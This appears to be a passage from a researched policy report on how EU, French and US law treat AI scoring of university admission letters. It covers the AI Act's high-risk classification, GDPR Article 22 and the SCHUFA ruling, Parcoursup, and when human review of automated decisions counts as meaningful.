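The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make it hard to argue that scoring the letters is only a preparatory task. A preparatory task comes before the assessment and doesn't evaluate the individual case. A score is an evaluation, and here it decides the outcome for two-thirds of applicants. Using one program to extract themes from the letters and another to rank them wouldn't help, because the Commission would treat the two as one system.

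A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if an exemption would otherwise apply. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as a person's interests, reliability or likely behaviour, so it includes scoring applicants' motivation or perseverance.

The European Commission's draft and its examples for education suggest the following classifications for tools a university might use. The entries on second scores and summaries are inferences.

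| Use | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Scoring all letters so that staff read only the top third | High-risk |
| Giving a second score to letters that a person also scores | High-risk, if the score evaluates personal qualities |
| Summarising letters and highlighting what staff should consider | Uncertain |
| Translating letters or sorting them by programme | Exempt |
| Checking finished decisions for inconsistencies | Exempt, if it doesn't profile anyone |
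| Answering applicants' questions about deadlines | Not on the high-risk list |

Stony Brook University in New York is testing tools that summarise essays and point out, for example, that an applicant was ill or looked after siblings. These summaries could restore context that a score alone loses. But the European Commission holds that labelling material as more or less useful is not a narrow procedural task, and a summary that highlights one hardship and omits another comes close to such labelling.

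Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the duties. The guidelines are a draft from May 2026. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), even a final version wouldn't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

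### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The university would have a legal problem well before December 2027. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated this restriction as a ban in principle, so it applies even if no applicant objects. Losing the chance of a university place is presumably significant, and no person took part in the 6,000 rejections.

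There are three exceptions, and none fits easily:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant. The university would have to show that it couldn't reasonably select students in another way.
- National or EU law authorises the decision and includes safeguards.
- The applicant gives explicit consent. This means little if refusing consent means not applying.

A university that relied on a contract or consent would also have to let applicants give their point of view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. This could take fairly little staff time. If 5% of the 6,000 rejected applicants asked for a human reading, and each reading took ten minutes, staff would need 50 hours, compared with 1,000 hours to read all 6,000 letters.

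Applicants write about illness, religion and ethnic origin in their letters, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for automated decisions based on such information. The university would need the applicant's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

The 2023 ruling matters most when a person formally makes the decision but follows a score. It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that rates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights behind it secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions.

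The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's production of a score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how the score was calculated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference because staff followed the scores so consistently.

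If an outside company scores the letters and an admissions officer approves the 6,000 rejections as a list, the situation is close to the SCHUFA case, and the company's scores would probably count as automated decisions. The ruling applies less directly if the university runs the program itself, because there is no third party and therefore no gap in legal protection to close. Even then, it would be hard to argue that a human made the decision if the officer approved the list without opening the files.

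The Court didn't say how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it, and rejection rates are a poor guide in selective admissions. If the university has 900 places for 9,000 applicants, it must reject 90% of them however it chooses. If staff carefully read the 6,000 low-scoring letters and admit 60 of the applicants, they have rejected 99% of the group, but they may have reached the same view as the machine independently. It would be better to test staff on a sample of these letters with the scores hidden. If they shortlist 10% of applicants without the scores and 1% with them, the scores strongly influence their decisions.

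### Parcoursup and the French compromise

In France, the dispute concerned Parcoursup, the national platform through which students apply for most first-year places, submitting a motivation text as well as their grades. *L’opacité de la sélection sur Parcoursup devant le Conseil Constitutionnel* (2020), a statement by the student union UNEF, describes the "local algorithms" that universities used to help rank applicants. These could be as simple as a formula for weighting grades, so their use doesn't show that a machine read the motivation texts.

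The law behind Parcoursup exempted universities from the usual duty of French public bodies to disclose the rules of their algorithms. Only rejected applicants could ask for the criteria and the reasons for their result, and only after the decision. UNEF argued that this violated the constitutional right of access to administrative documents.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) upheld the law on the condition that each institution, once the admissions round is over, publishes the criteria it used and reports how far it relied on algorithms. The Council accepted that some secrecy protects the independence of the academics who review applications, but found that permanent secrecy towards everyone except the applicants went too far.

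The Council also relied on the rule that a university can't base an admissions decision on an algorithm alone. A commission of staff must assess the merits of the applications, and then the head of the institution decides. The university in the example would not meet this requirement, because no commission assesses the 6,000 low-scoring applicants. The ruling doesn't specify how long a commission must spend on each file, or whether it has to read the motivation text.

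The ministry for higher education told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that it would provide training and written guidance to help programmes produce the reports. A court later ruled that outsiders can't obtain the algorithms or their source code. The ministry told the Assemblée that this was a balanced compromise between transparency and the secrecy of deliberations. A researcher can therefore learn from the reports that a university gave the motivation text a certain weight, but can't change one fact about an applicant and run the program again, as Collier did in London.

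The GDPR also applies to Parcoursup. From December 2027, the AI Act's duties will apply to local algorithms that count as AI and are new or significantly redesigned from then on. Older ones intended for public authorities, which probably include public universities, have until August 2030 to comply. A formula that staff wrote by hand may not count as AI, in which case the GDPR and discrimination law would cover any discrimination it caused.

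### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on automated admissions decisions. The main limits come from discrimination law, which applies whether a person or a machine reads the letter. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin at universities that receive federal money, as nearly all do. Title IX bans sex discrimination, although it doesn't cover undergraduate admissions at private universities. Under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, universities generally can't give applicants an advantage for their race, but they may consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life.

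A rule that deducted points for foreign-sounding names would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. Rules that disadvantage an ethnic group indirectly are harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. If a program marks down plain English and this hurts applicants from one ethnic group more than others, a rejected applicant would have to show that the university intended this effect. She may not even know that a program scored her letter. Federal agencies can sometimes act against unintended effects, but the president ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases low priority.

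Some states have gone further, including Colorado, whose 2024 AI law covered systems that are a substantial factor in decisions about access to education. Institutions using these systems would have had to assess their impact, notify applicants and, where feasible, offer an appeal with human review. Legislators later postponed the start from February to June 2026 to allow time for changes, so the 2024 text may not reflect what colleges there must do now.

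California's privacy regulations cover automated admissions decisions and give organisations already using such systems until January 2027 to comply. They apply only to businesses, so they exclude public universities and most non-profit ones. A large for-profit college that used software to reject 6,000 applicants, with no person reading their letters, would have to tell applicants about the software and, with some exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a person. To count as human involvement under the regulations, a reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

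Congress is still collecting facts. In its letter of 7 September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office three questions:

- How do colleges use AI to select students for admission and scholarships, and how common is this?
- How do colleges check that AI outputs are accurate and treat applicants impartially?
- How do selected colleges detect and deal with applicants' own use of AI, and how well do they think this works?

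The university in the example would have the most trouble with the second question. It could report how well the program's scores match those of its staff on the top 3,000 letters, but it would have no human scores for the other 6,000, where a mistake does the most harm. *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Walberg, said he hoped the work would help determine whether Congress should act. The request imposes no duties on colleges.

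The National Association for College Admission Counseling's 2025 ethics guide asks colleges to use AI in line with transparency, integrity, fairness and respect for students' dignity. Rejecting 6,000 applicants whose letters no person read, without telling them that a machine scored the letters, seems hard to reconcile with transparency or dignity. But the principles are too general to settle whether the university could do the same if it told applicants.

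### When a human decision is enough

Universities often answer criticism by pointing out that people make the final decisions. In Europe, the strength of this defense depends on the law and on what staff do with low-scoring letters.

| What staff do with the 6,000 low-scoring applications | Solely automated under the GDPR? | Enough for Parcoursup? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No |
| Approve the rejections as a list | Probably | Probably not |
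| Glance at each letter with its score in view | Depends on whether they ever overrule the score | Unclear |
| Read each letter and weigh it with the rest of the file | No | Yes |

Under the AI Act, the system is high-risk in all four cases. The European Commission explains that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that a provider can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems just by requiring a person to take part. Human oversight is one of those duties. If Virginia Tech were in Europe, it would pass the GDPR test because a person still scores every essay, but it would probably still be running a high-risk system.

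The law is least certain when a person only glances at each letter. European data protection authorities expect meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. Purdue's coordinator had an average of 12 seconds per statement, including the model's scores and reasons. A coordinator working at that speed may have the authority but can't consider much of the evidence. A record of how often staff overruled the machine, and in which direction, would be more convincing than a statement that they could overrule it.

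In most American states, a university doesn't need a human to make admissions decisions. Having a human decide doesn't protect it from a discrimination claim, since a person who knowingly applies a discriminatory score is also discriminating.

### The universities' case against heavy duties

Universities can argue that the AI Act's strict duties would leave applicants worse off if they led a university to abandon a machine that works better than its human readers. Juan Espinoza of Virginia Tech told Gecker that people get tired and have bad days, whereas AI is consistent. Yet a European university can have tired staff skim statements for two minutes each without measuring how often they disagree or registering anything in a database.

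The cost of compliance could matter most to small programmes. If it were €90,000 a year, an invented figure, a university with 9,000 letters would pay €10 per letter, while a programme with 300 would pay €300 per letter and would do better to pay people to read them. The EU has acknowledged that the compliance burden is "heavier than expected", which it attributes to standards and authorities not being in place on time.

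The argument is right about the unequal treatment, but it assumes the machine is better. Most of the provider's duties amount to checking whether it is, and universities that use machine readers have published little evidence of this. Another reason to be stricter with a machine is that its faults affect more letters. If 30 people divide 9,000 letters equally, one reader's dislike of a certain kind of school affects 300 of them, while the same fault in a program affects all 9,000.

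The Act also leaves universities a less regulated way to improve human reading. Staff could read and decide first, and a program could then look for inconsistent decisions, such as similar applications with different results. The Commission's draft exempts such checks if they only inform a proper human review and don't profile anyone. The checks wouldn't save reading time, which is what most universities want from a machine, but they would address the inconsistency that universities cite as a reason for using one.
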